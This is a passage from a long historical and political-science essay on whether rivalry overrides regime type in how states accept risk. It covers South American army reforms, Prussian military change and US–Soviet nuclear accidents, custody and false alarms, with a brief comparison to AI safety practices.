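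Chinese citizens can't vote the Communist Party out. Its leaders may still watch public opinion closely to avoid unrest, but they also control much of what people read about AI and foreign rivals. Chinese enthusiasm may therefore be partly a result of government policy, whereas the domestic argument depends on opinion restraining that policy. In the military AI survey, Chinese respondents rated their own country 6.17 out of 7 for behaving responsibly in the world, while Americans rated theirs 4.64. The Chinese figure could reflect sincere approval, years of official messages or caution about criticising the government to a pollster.

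Officials may also differ from the public they govern. In a comparison they had not planned in advance, Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job than among people with none of these. Few people in the first group are likely to make national policy. But if senior officials resemble them, averages for the whole population would overstate how cautious decision-makers are, in democracies and party-states alike.

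## How rival states have copied each other's armies and weapons

Armed forces are a good place to test whether competition makes states alike. Waltz expected governments to copy successful rivals' weapons and military organisation in particular, and armies are far better documented than opinions. But a government can copy a rival's weapon without copying the organisation that runs it, or copy both and ignore the safety practices around them. Of the three, safety practice is the most closely related to risk appetite, and scholars of military imitation have written the least about it.

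### South America after 1871

In 1870 and 1871 Prussia and its German allies defeated France, whose army much of the world had admired. Chile, Argentina and Brazil then set out to copy the Prussian army. In *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, Resende-Santos (2007) extends structural realism to argue that they did so mainly because they feared one another.

Chile went first. It was winning a war against Peru and Bolivia, but its conquests made its neighbours more hostile, and Chileans feared that Argentina would attack next. In 1885 Chile hired a German mission led by Captain Emil Körner. Madrid (2025), in *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America*, gives most of the dates and quantities for what followed:

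| | Chile | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large purchases of German weapons | 1890s: 100,000 Mauser rifles, Krupp artillery | 1889: 60,000 Mauser rifles | Early 1900s: several hundred thousand Mauser rifles, Krupp cannons |
| Foreign training | German mission, 1885 | German mission, 1899 | Officers sent to Germany from 1906; French mission, 1919 |
| Conscription | 1900 | 1901 | Law in 1908, first applied in 1916 |

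Some of these reforms coincided with a threat of war. Argentina and Chile came close to war several times between 1898 and 1902. In those years Argentina hired its German mission, Chile introduced conscription, and Argentina answered with a similar law a year later.

The decade before that fits less well. Argentina was one of the richest countries in the world, yet Resende-Santos finds that it kept relying on its old army for about ten years after Chile began its reforms, and not for lack of money. It bought weapons quickly but was slow to change who served and how they trained. In 1894 it bought so much equipment that one senior officer thought it could "burn half of Chile", but the war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, did not warn until 1896 that it was "no longer possible to improvise armies as in the past".

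Brazil was slower still. The first two presidents of its republic, founded in 1889, were soldiers who knew how weak the army was. But civilians distrusted the military, and state governments used their power over a weak national government to block conscription, as Andrew Kirkendall recounts in a review of Resende-Santos's book quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies*. Brazil did not hire a foreign military mission until after Germany had lost the First World War, and it chose a French one.

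Fear of the neighbours gave all three governments a reason to copy, but domestic opponents could delay the copying for a decade or more. This isn't a comparison of democracies with autocracies, because none of the three was a democracy in the modern sense. Brazil was a monarchy until 1889, and fraudulent elections were common across the region.

### How deep the copying went

Chile's new army looked more Prussian than it was. According to a summary in the *Handbook of Latin American Studies*, Sater and Herwig (1999) argue in *The Grand Illusion* that it was ill-fed, poorly equipped and corrupt. Some of the German trainers made it worse by seeking profits from weapons sales and land deals. The starting date of the Prussian reforms is also doubtful. Ibarrola Zamora argues in *Las reformas de las fuerzas chilenas de tierra* that the Chilean government's own reforms in the late 1880s discarded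 Körner's first Prussian measures.

Bolivia made many of the same changes, with less effect than in Chile. It bought foreign weapons, introduced conscription and hired a French military mission in 1905 and a German one in 1910. On a 0-to-4 scale of how far an army appoints people on merit, Bolivia averaged 1.25 in both the last three decades of the nineteenth century and the first three of the twentieth, while Chile's average rose from 1.59 to 2.92. Madrid warns that these scores are rough, but also judges from the historical record that Bolivia's transformation was "largely illusory".

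International competition led states to copy each other's armies, which changed the balance of power within South American countries as well as between them, in ways the sponsors didn't intend. Across South America, major revolts led by people outside the state fell from 22 per decade between 1830 and 1899 to nine per decade between 1900 and 1929, because rebels no longer expected to beat the army. Revolts from inside the state, mostly military coups, hardly fell. Kirkendall notes that the civilian governments that introduced the military changes ended up with less authority over their soldiers.

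### Where the mass army came from

Prussia had itself copied others. In a 1993 article, the political scientist Barry Posen argued that the mass army spread because it won wars. As Mylonas (2021) summarises the argument in *State of Nationalism (SoN)*, states had no higher authority to protect them and had to match the new armies or perish, so they adopted them, along with policies that taught their populations to feel like a nation.

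*War and Nationalism* (2015) quotes Posen's view that the first mass army "depended ultimately upon a political revolution", the French one. Competition then led monarchies that hated the revolution to copy the mass army. This is a good example for the view that rivalry overrides ideology, but it also shows a regime change determining what other states had to compete with.

Armies might also have grown without much copying. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in how many people states mobilised. They attribute the growth to railways, which allowed states to move and supply huge forces. If they are right, armies grew large in many countries partly because those countries all had railways.

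Avant (2000), in *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies*, doubts that citizen armies were the only model that would have worked. At Jena and Auerstedt in 1806, Napoleon's armies crushed Prussia, which still relied heavily on foreign mercenaries. Reformers concluded that citizens fight better than hired men. Yet the Prussians had outnumbered the French by almost two to one at Auerstedt. Their commander was incompetent, their princes insisted on separate commands, and their king thought spying was beneath him. Conservative officers reasonably argued that Prussia needed better leaders and more professional troops. Britain did well against Napoleon with an army that included many foreigners.

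The reformers won the argument because the Prussian military aristocracy was divided and because they had allies who wanted a constitution. Prussia then won battles with its citizen army, and other countries took it as the model of a modern force. Avant's explanation is that a state reforms its army when a military failure discredits the old way *and* the ruling group is divided or indifferent about the change:

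| Case | Recent military failure | Ruling group divided on the army | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, before and during the Revolution | Yes | Yes | Reform |
| Prussia before 1806 | No | Yes | Plans only |
| Prussia after 1806 | Yes | Yes | Reform |
| Britain after losing its American colonies | Yes | No | Little reform |
| Britain after Waterloo | No | No | No reform |
| Britain in the 1870s | Yes | Yes | Reform |

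The explanation fits all six cases perfectly, which should make us a little suspicious. Six is a small number, and Avant knew how each case ended when deciding whether the ruling group was divided. The British failures behind the reforms of the 1870s include the Crimean War, which Britain won despite performing embarrassingly.

Still, pressure produced reform only where domestic politics allowed it, which is evidence against override. The statistical studies of nuclear weapons did not include this kind of interaction. A defender of override can reply that the pressures weren't equal. Losing America did not threaten Britain's existence, while the defeats of 1806 nearly destroyed the Prussian state. Those defeats also ruined the king's confidence in his conservative advisers, so the pressure itself helped to shift the balance in domestic politics.

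Prussia was selective about what it copied. Its reformers wanted military service to bring a share in political power. The king supported them while the crisis lasted, but by 1819 they had lost their influence, and Prussia kept its citizen army without granting the citizens a constitution.

### Cost and reorganisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a more general explanation in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that a state is more likely to adopt a military innovation if it can afford it and can reorganise its armed forces enough to use it. A state that can't may instead find an ally or look for a way to counter the innovation.

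Germany adopted the dreadnought, the heavily armed battleship that Britain launched in 1906. Dreadnoughts were extremely expensive, but Germany could afford them. They also made older battleships obsolete, which hurt Britain more because it had a larger old fleet to replace. This helped Germany narrow the gap between the two navies.

Most navies did not copy the aircraft carrier. Carrier fleets are expensive, and a navy has to learn to run an airfield at sea and build its tactics around aircraft instead of guns. Horowitz finds that most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, so the pressure to compete made their navies less like the leading one.

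Regime type doesn't explain which navies adapted to aircraft carriers either. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* recounts that the American and Japanese navies embraced carriers between the world wars, while the British navy, despite an early lead, failed to adapt its command structure and doctrine. On carriers, the democratic United States was closer to Imperial Japan than to democratic Britain.

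The theory's weak point is that organisational capacity is hard to measure. When Horowitz applies the theory to terrorist groups, he uses a group's age as a sign of how rigid it is. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, argue that size would be a better proxy. If researchers can choose the measure after seeing who adopted what, they can make the theory fit too many cases. The theory also concerns what states are able to do, rather than what risks they are willing to take. A navy may lack carriers because it is poor or badly organised, and its government's appetite for risk may have nothing to do with it.

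### Safety practice is a different thing to copy

Resende-Santos traces how Chile copied weapons, conscription, officer training and the general staff. Avant studies who served as soldiers, and Horowitz studies weapons and the organisations needed to use them. None of them sets out to study how armies stored explosives, investigated accidents or decided when a weapon was too dangerous to use. The historical evidence that rivals become alike is therefore mostly about weapons and, less consistently, organisations.

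The naval race before the First World War suggests how far safety can diverge when weapons converge. Britain and Germany both built battlecruisers, fast ships with guns as heavy as a dreadnought's. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, three British battlecruisers blew up, killing more than 3,000 men. No German one did. Many historians blame British crews who, in order to fire faster, had left magazine doors open and stacked propellant outside them. German crews had become more careful after a fire nearly destroyed the battlecruiser *Seydlitz* the year before. (German propellant was also less likely to explode, so handling may not be the whole explanation.)

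Although Britain had the more accountable government, it handled ammunition more dangerously than its rival. One battle can't establish much about regimes, but it shows that two rivals can spend a decade matching each other's ships and still handle ammunition differently.

Competition gives a government a direct reason to match a rival's weapons, but a much weaker reason to match its safety measures. A government that falls behind in weapons may lose the next war, while one that falls behind in safety mainly endangers its own people, and perhaps only if it is unlucky.

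Weapons are also easier to obtain. Krupp sold artillery to Chile and cannons to Brazil, and neither had to change its politics to take delivery. Safety practice often requires giving somebody the authority to say no, such as an inspector who can halt a test or a junior officer who can report a fault without being punished. That is the kind of change Brazil's state governments and Britain's aristocratic officers resisted when it threatened their own position. A personalist ruler who fears independent officers could buy the same missile as a democratic rival and still refuse to let anyone stop its launch. Regime type could then matter more for safety than for weapons, and a study that counted only weapons would miss it. (Nuclear safety devices are partly an exception, because a government can install a device more easily than it can change a habit.)

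### How far the comparison extends to AI

Horowitz's two conditions apply fairly well to AI. Training a frontier system is very expensive, so few can do it. Using a system that someone else has released is cheap, but an army or ministry has to reorganise its work to benefit much from it. We should therefore expect many states to have similar AI, but far fewer to use it in similar ways.

The comparison with military copying is weaker at explaining why AI systems are similar. Nineteenth-century governments chose which army to copy with a particular enemy in mind. Commercial firms build most AI systems, and they learn from published research and open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. American and Chinese systems would probably look much alike even if the two governments were on good terms, just as railways let every country that had them field larger armies. Technical similarity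 is therefore poor evidence of race pressure.

Safety measures spread unevenly by the same routes. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and that training comes with the download, although users can often remove it with further training. The download does not include the developer's tests before release, its monitoring of users or its authority to withdraw the product. But firms publish some of their safety methods, and a competitor can adopt a published test without hiring a foreign mission or asking permission. AI safety practices might therefore spread more easily than military safety practices did, though the history of armies offers little evidence of how much more easily.

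Prussia's defeat by France in 1806, as Avant describes it, may be the more useful precedent. Prussian reformers credited France's victory to its citizen soldiers, although there were several other explanations. The reformers prevailed because they had a plan ready and allies who wanted the same thing. Similarly, if a laboratory takes the lead in AI after dropping a safeguard, the real cause may be better chips or better data. But companies that already wanted to drop the safeguard will be able to tell their governments that dropping it produced the lead.

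## Nuclear weapons accidents and command in the United States and the Soviet Union

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union matched most new American nuclear weapons within a few years, but it didn't copy how the United States managed them. Each country was the other's main enemy, so comparing them comes close to comparing a democracy and a party-state under the same race pressure. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was ahead for much of the period, had allies close to Soviet territory and relied more heavily on bombers.

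### Bombers in the air

American commanders feared that a surprise attack would destroy their bombers on the ground. In 1958 General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), began keeping some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011), SAC had flown more than 6,000 of these missions by early 1961. At times it had 12 of the bombers in the air at once, and during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 it flew up to 75 missions a day.

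The bombs had also just become quicker to use. In earlier designs, the nuclear material was kept in a separate capsule that crews inserted only when they needed a working bomb. New "sealed-pit" weapons contained it permanently, so a crash could now involve a complete hydrogen bomb. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) record how officials described the danger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower in August 1958 that the probability "approaches zero". A 1959 study at Sandia, a laboratory that engineers American nuclear weapons, more candidly described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because the armed forces needed weapons that were ready to use.

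If Eisenhower believed the briefing, the country was running more risk than he had agreed to accept. The officers who wanted the weapons ready also supplied the estimates of how dangerous it was to keep them ready.

The Sandia study warned that an accidental explosion could cause "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". This somewhat supports the argument that accountability encourages care, since fear of the public's reaction gave the laboratory a reason to make bombs safer. The same fear also gave officials a reason to keep quiet about accidents that did not cause an explosion.

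### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of about four megatons each. The break-up pulled the safety pins out of one bomb. Its parachute opened, and it went through most of its arming sequence on the way down. A switch in the "safe" position prevented a nuclear explosion. The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact with the ground turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts inside.

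The switch that protected North Carolina from one bomb failed in the other. Parker Jones, who ran Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, later wrote that this type of bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne-alert role" (The Dispatch, *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961*, 2013). In an internal film quoted on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data (2013), Sandia engineers counted some 30 other incidents in which such a switch had operated by accident. The Air Force strengthened the B-52's structure, but SAC continued airborne alert for seven more years.

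On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven airmen died and four bombs fell, one of them into the sea. According to Atomic Archive's *Palomares accident*, the conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and released radioactive material (the National Security Archive says three). Americans removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. A nuclear explosion occurs only if the conventional explosives squeeze the nuclear core evenly. Designers had tried to ensure that a blast starting at a single point would not cause one, a property called one-point safety, and the design seems to have worked at Palomares.

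Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a crew had to abandon a B-52 near Thule in Greenland after seat cushions placed too close to a heater caught fire. The bomber had been monitoring a missile-warning radar so that, if headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the cause was a technical fault or a Soviet attack. All four bombs broke up on the sea ice and scattered plutonium, again without a nuclear explosion. SAC ended airborne alert the next day.

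In 1961, when armed bomber flights seemed far more valuable, SAC continued them after an accident that came closer to a nuclear explosion than the 1968 Thule crash did. By 1968 it was keeping only four armed bombers in the air, because it had more Minuteman missiles and better warning of an attack, and it ended the flights after the crash. The regime was the same in both years, so the change fits the view that race pressure determines how much danger a state accepts. However, military need wasn't the only difference, because the Thule crash also caused a diplomatic crisis with Denmark, which governed Greenland and had a nuclear-free policy.

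### Repairs and the people who demanded them

A review after Thule recommended that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere in an arsenal of ten thousand weapons be no more than one in a million per year, and this became the standard. But in the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers found they couldn't calculate how likely some weapons were to explode in a fire or crash, so nobody could say whether the arsenal met the standard. Senior officials decided that, since no accidental nuclear explosion had happened yet, it was acceptable to do more studies and improve the weapons gradually.

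William Stevens, a former Sandia official, recorded the arguments that followed in an internal history that the National Security Archive (2022) obtained and published. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president of Sandia, wrote that seven air-delivered weapons had safety problems so serious that the military should retire or modify them. Stevens describes the official response as "mostly delaying actions". When Sandia's staff displayed burned and crushed weapon parts on a board, defence officials were furious because they saw the presentation as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

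Officials also evaded questions about the warhead on a short-range missile that B-52s carried while on alert. That changed in 1989 and 1990, after Senator John Glenn took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* exposed the problem. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney then permanently banned crews from loading the missile onto alert bombers in peacetime.

The ban fits the view that institutions still decide how much danger a state accepts, since officials acted soon after Congress and the press found out. But secrecy had kept the subject from both for years, and by the end of 1990 the Cold War was almost over, so the military gave up much less under the ban than it would have in 1974.

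### Locks on the weapons

By the early 1960s, the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in several allied countries. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally ill soldier might fire one. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO forces in Europe until plans for locks were under way. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all the weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

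A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents it from arming without the correct code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, explains that the American military strongly opposed the locks. Officers resented the implied distrust and feared that a lock might stop a weapon from working in a war. Their resistance weakened partly because this safety device also increased readiness. With the locks, the military could place weapons nearer the front without giving the Soviets usable bombs if they captured them.

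*When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) adds a political reason. Many senior generals considered Kennedy too young and too liberal and took the order as an insult, although Kennedy's main worries were the host countries and the possibility that enemy troops would overrun the bases.

The locks spread slowly, and in 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none. Minuteman missiles in the United States had a separate coded control by then, but Bellovin reports that the code was 00000000. Blair (2014), in *MAD FICTION*, confirms that launch crews needed no unlock code before 1977. Bruce Blair had served in Strategic Air Command, and Bellovin credits him with alerting Congress to the problem. The older safeguard required two officers to turn two keys, several metres apart, within seconds of each other, but launch officers had worked out that one person could do it with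 a spoon and a piece of string.

The US Strategic Air Command made the codes on its missiles useless because it cared more about being able to launch than about civilian control. An outsider who saw only the equipment would have concluded that civilians had tight control over the missiles.

### People watching people

The United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. The Soviets declined, saying they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". Bellovin describes a system in which the army, the KGB (the Soviet security service) and a political officer shared control of nuclear weapons.

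The Soviet troops who would fire a warhead did not normally look after it. A CIA report (1963) describes KGB guards protecting the storage depots and escorting warheads to the units receiving them. A secretive branch of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, maintained the weapons. According to Scripps News' *This Russian Force Stands Between Putin And A Nuclear Strike*, it still keeps custody of a weapon until take-off. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), a research website, notes that similar storage rules appear to cover Russia's heavy bombers.

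A Soviet navigator's account suggests how strictly some units kept to this. In Sokov's *Controlling Soviet/Russian Nuclear Weapons in Times of Instability*, the navigator recalls serving at an air base near Khabarovsk in August 1991, when the directorate's staff loaded nuclear weapons onto the regiment's aircraft. The navigator could not remember this ever happening before. SAC crews had routinely flown with such weapons thirty years earlier.

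The Communist Party had a political motive for this arrangement. It faced no electoral threat, but its own generals could overthrow it, so its leaders wanted nuclear weapons out of any one officer's reach. As a by-product, there were fewer chances for accidents. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, in *The Conundrum of Close Calls*, point out that weapons in a guarded store are harder to steal but easier for an enemy to destroy. The party accepted that risk for its aircraft weapons during an intense rivalry, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that race pressure overrides regime type.

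The Soviet Union did not accept the same disadvantage for its missiles. By the 1970s it had, like the United States, many missiles with warheads attached that crews could launch within minutes.

Having officials watch one another also offered no protection if they joined forces. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the head of the KGB, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff were able to take control of the arsenal from President Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost his portable launch console for about 73 hours. The coup's leaders put nuclear forces on higher alert. Sokov believes they could have ordered retaliation if the warning system had reported an attack, and Pauly and Sagan think it plausible that they could have launched without such a report.

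### The launch pad at Baikonur

The Soviet Union was cautious with warheads but not with rockets. In October 1960 engineers at the Baikonur test site were preparing the first flight of the R-16, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union badly needed because the United States was ahead in missiles, despite American fears of a missile gap. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, wanted to launch before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November.

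The missile developed faults after crews had filled it with toxic, self-igniting fuel. The safe course was to drain it and start again, but that would have caused a long delay. Nedelin had the crews repair it with the fuel on board, and sat on a chair close to the missile while they worked. On 24 October the second-stage engine fired on the pad and burst the tanks below. The fire killed at least 74 people, including Nedelin.

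The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash. An official inquiry punished nobody, on the grounds that the people responsible were already dead. The public did not read about the disaster until 1989.

Rivalry explains much of the hurry, but regime type could explain why nobody stopped it, since a marshal outranked everyone at the pad and no journalist or legislator would ever ask what had happened. Americans also did dangerous work around fuelled missiles. In August 1965 a fire killed 53 workers who were modifying a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas. Crews had removed the missile's warhead but left the fuelled missile inside. The two disasters were of similar size, and the clearest difference between the two systems is that American newspapers reported the Searcy fire at once.

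### Retaliation without leaders

Each government feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could order a response. Soviet submarines off the American coast could have destroyed Washington in about six minutes. A state that couldn't retaliate after losing its leaders might tempt its rival to strike first.

American presidents gave senior and some mid-ranking officers conditional authority to launch nuclear weapons. Blair writes that Kennedy's advisers thought Eisenhower's version of this policy was dangerous and wanted to end it, but Kennedy did not want to overrule a revered general, so he neither renewed nor revoked the letters granting the authority. General Power, who led Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, took this to mean that he could order a launch if he lost contact with the president.

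Soviet leaders refused to delegate in this way. Blair attributes this to a political culture of centralised control, and says that they instead dug deep bunkers and built a "dead hand" to automate retaliation. The system, called Perimeter, entered service in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed some of the people involved for *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes it as only partly automatic:

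1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checks whether it can still communicate with the general staff.
3. If explosions have occurred and contact is lost, authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. Those officers can launch special rockets that fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

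According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a version with no people in it, and the leadership decided against it.

The two solutions differed mainly in whom the leaders trusted. American presidents gave generals standing authority in peacetime, while Soviet leaders held it back until they had turned Perimeter on and an attack had apparently killed them. Technology doesn't explain the difference, because the United States could also broadcast launch orders by rocket, using six Minuteman missiles in Missouri. Eisenhower delegated in the 1950s, when communications were far worse than in 1985, which complicates the comparison. But Soviet communications were also bad in the 1950s, and there is no sign that Soviet leaders delegated then.

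Perimeter might have made a mistaken launch less likely, since leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real. But it also created a risk that a few isolated officers would misread an accident or a limited attack. Nobody has published enough about the system to say which effect was larger.

### False alarms

Both countries also relied on early-warning systems that could be wrong. The best-known American false alarms came from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command.

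| | November 1979, United States | June 1980, United States | September 1983, Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Training data that simulated a Soviet attack entered the live system | A worn-out computer chip put random 2s into messages about the number of incoming missiles | Sunlight reflecting off clouds set off satellite sensors |
| What the displays showed | About 1,400 missiles | 2 missiles, then 200, later 2,020 | 5 missiles, one after another |
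| Flight time of such missiles | Up to about 30 minutes | As little as 6 minutes from submarines | About 30 minutes |
| Who stopped the error | NORAD staff, who found nothing on the radars and satellites | NORAD staff, who found nothing on the sensors | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov |
| When the public heard | Within a day | Within days | In the 1990s |

On the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Pavel Podvig (2023) gives a minute-by-minute account of the effects of the chip, which cost less than 50 cents. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, SAC ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later. But the duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre, whose screen now showed missiles, began a conference call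 and then raised it to a more serious level, which brought in more senior officers. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off. The alert ended after 33 minutes, by which time land-based missiles would have landed.

The fault returned on 6 June, possibly because NORAD had restored the same computer configuration to find it. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines, although everyone involved knew that the system had been producing false readings. Podvig thinks the assumption that the Soviets could attack at any minute had shaped both the checklists and the judgement of the people using them. According to a command history published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs then instructed commanders not to raise the alert on unconfirmed data.

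Petrov had less information to work with. The Soviet satellites were new, and Soviet radars could not confirm an attack until late in the missiles' flight. He reported a false alarm to his superiors, partly because a real American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. Petrov had no authority to launch a counterattack, although popular accounts such as Gizmodo's credit him with deciding against one. Officers above him might also have doubted the warning or waited for the radars to confirm it.

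Equipment and geography explain most of the apparent difference between an American system in which many people checked one another and a Soviet system that depended on one man. The United States could put warning radars in Greenland and Britain, where they would detect Soviet missiles early, while the Soviet Union had no allies in similar positions around North America. Some of the faults were also matters of chance, since a Soviet chip could have failed in the same way.

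Regime type had more influence on how each country reacted to the alarms. After the June 1980 alarms, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated and published a report. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log properly. American openness also let the Soviets learn how unreliable their enemy's warning system was. According to UPI (2019), the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Jimmy Carter about the "tremendous danger" of the 1979 error. Carter's successor could not make the same complaint in 1983 because the Soviets had not disclosed their false alarm.

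### Whether careful organisations can avoid accidents

These accidents may owe less to rivalry or regime type than to the nature of large organisations. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will occasionally fail however careful people are, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and failures spread before anyone can intervene. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, were more hopeful. They found that organisations can handle dangerous technology very reliably if their leaders put safety first, train staff constantly, provide backups and learn from mistakes, an approach that became known as high-reliability theory.

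Scott Sagan compared high-reliability theory with Perrow's normal accident theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of American nuclear forces. The case should have favoured high-reliability theory, because Strategic Air Command was disciplined, well funded and aware of the stakes. Sagan found a long series of near misses, and thought Perrow's theory explained them better.

During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A satellite had come into view while a test tape simulating such an attack was running. Simulated data caused another false alarm 17 years later, in 1979. Backups could also cause false alarms. The bomber at Thule was meant to prevent one, but if it had crashed into the radar station, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it would have in a real attack.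 Sagan argued that organisations also learn little for political reasons, because people hide mistakes to avoid blame and secrecy helps them do so.

La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that the Berkeley group had never promised safety without accidents. It had studied how some organisations do much better than Perrow's theory would predict, and La Porte saw the two approaches as complementary. The nuclear record offers some support for this. One-point safety worked at Palomares and Thule, and NORAD's staff checked the displays against the sensors, as their job required.

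Pauly and Sagan suggest judging a near miss by how close it came to disaster, whether planning or luck prevented it, and what the organisation learned. By these criteria, Palomares mostly reflects well on the designers. Goldsboro is worse, because the switch that worked was of a type that a crash could operate by accident, and SAC kept flying the same missions.

The lack of an accidental nuclear explosion puts only a loose limit on the risk. Blair cites a document that the journalist Eric Schlosser discovered, which lists 32 serious accidents with American weapons between 1950 and 1968. If each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of the 32 caused one ($0.91^{32} \approx 0.05$). So the record is consistent with a risk per accident from almost zero to about 9%.

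Perrow's theory suggests that race pressure could increase danger in both regimes without changing either's risk appetite. Fear of a surprise attack leads commanders to keep weapons assembled and ready to launch in minutes, which leaves less time to catch a mistake. Leaders may take more risk without noticing, as Eisenhower perhaps did in 1958.

### Accidents nobody reported

The American record is much fuller than the Soviet one. In the United States, citizens can request government documents, laboratory engineers write histories, and legislators publish reports. But the 12th Main Directorate was "effectively invisible to public view" in Soviet times, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *12th Main Directorate*. Counting known accidents would therefore make the democracy look worse. For example, if outsiders hypothetically knew of 3 serious Soviet accidents and had learned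 of only one in ten, the true total would be about 30, close to the American 32.

The American record also has gaps. NORAD did not record its random computer failures before June 1980, although it told the Senate investigators that they happened two or three times a year. The public heard about the Goldsboro crash immediately but did not see Jones's assessment of it until 2013. According to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), defence officials said in 1979 that the false alarm had not been urgent enough to notify senior officials, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that the alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Witnesses still disagree about whether the president's emergency command aircraft took off that day.

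Some comparisons are still valid despite this bias. Neither country could have hidden an accidental nuclear explosion on its territory from the other's monitoring stations, so we can be fairly confident that neither had one. Standing practices are also harder to hide than single accidents. American radar operators would have noticed Soviet bombers circling near North America day and night, and since 1991 dozens of former Soviet officers have described who held the warheads and who could order a launch.

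### Sorting the causes

| Difference | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| SAC flew armed bombers around the clock, and Soviet bomber crews did not | Military doctrine and geography, reinforced by the party's control of warheads |
| The United States put locks on weapons in Europe first | Geography, since those weapons were in other countries |
| The Soviet Union turned down locks in 1971 and relied on the KGB | Regime type |
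| American generals held launch authority in peacetime, and Soviet generals did not | Regime type, with some effect from timing |
| NORAD could check an alarm against more sensors than Petrov could | Technology and geography |
| The Soviet government hid the Baikonur disaster for 29 years | Regime type |

Airborne alert is the hardest of these differences to attribute to regime type. The Soviet Union had fewer long-range bombers and tankers than the United States and put more of its money into missiles, so it might have kept its bombers on the ground under any government. Launch authority is the clearest case of a regime-type difference, because both countries faced the same danger and had similar technology but made opposite choices.

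Regime type therefore still mattered under some of the strongest race pressure in history, though it made the Soviet party-state more cautious than the United States about custody and launch authority. The older argument about coups predicts this, because a party that rules without elections has more to fear from its own officers. The argument that voters make leaders careful does not, and American voters had little influence over SAC because they didn't know what it was doing. Blair notes that defence secretaries and presidents often didn't know either.

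Rivalry still pushed the two countries toward similar policies where speed seemed most important. The Soviet Union followed the United States in preparing to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before any warhead had landed. A false alarm is most dangerous under this policy.

Party control does not guarantee caution with warheads either. In October 1966, during the upheaval of Mao's Cultural Revolution, China test-fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. Pauly and Sagan cite Mark Stokes, who argues that China learned from that period and has since put the safety of its weapons ahead of their readiness. The same party was in power and faced nuclear-armed rivals throughout.

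## Plutonium plants, submarines and germ weapons in the Cold War

Plutonium plants, submarine reactors and germ laboratories are a better guide than warheads to how careful each government was when the people in danger were mainly workers, sailors and neighbours. The Soviet Communist Party kept warheads away from its officers partly because a warhead would be useful in a coup, a motive that did not apply to radioactive waste. The United States and the Soviet Union competed in all three kinds of programme. As with warheads, a difference between the two countries is better evidence on whether race pressure overrides regime type than a similarity is.

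### Hanford and Mayak

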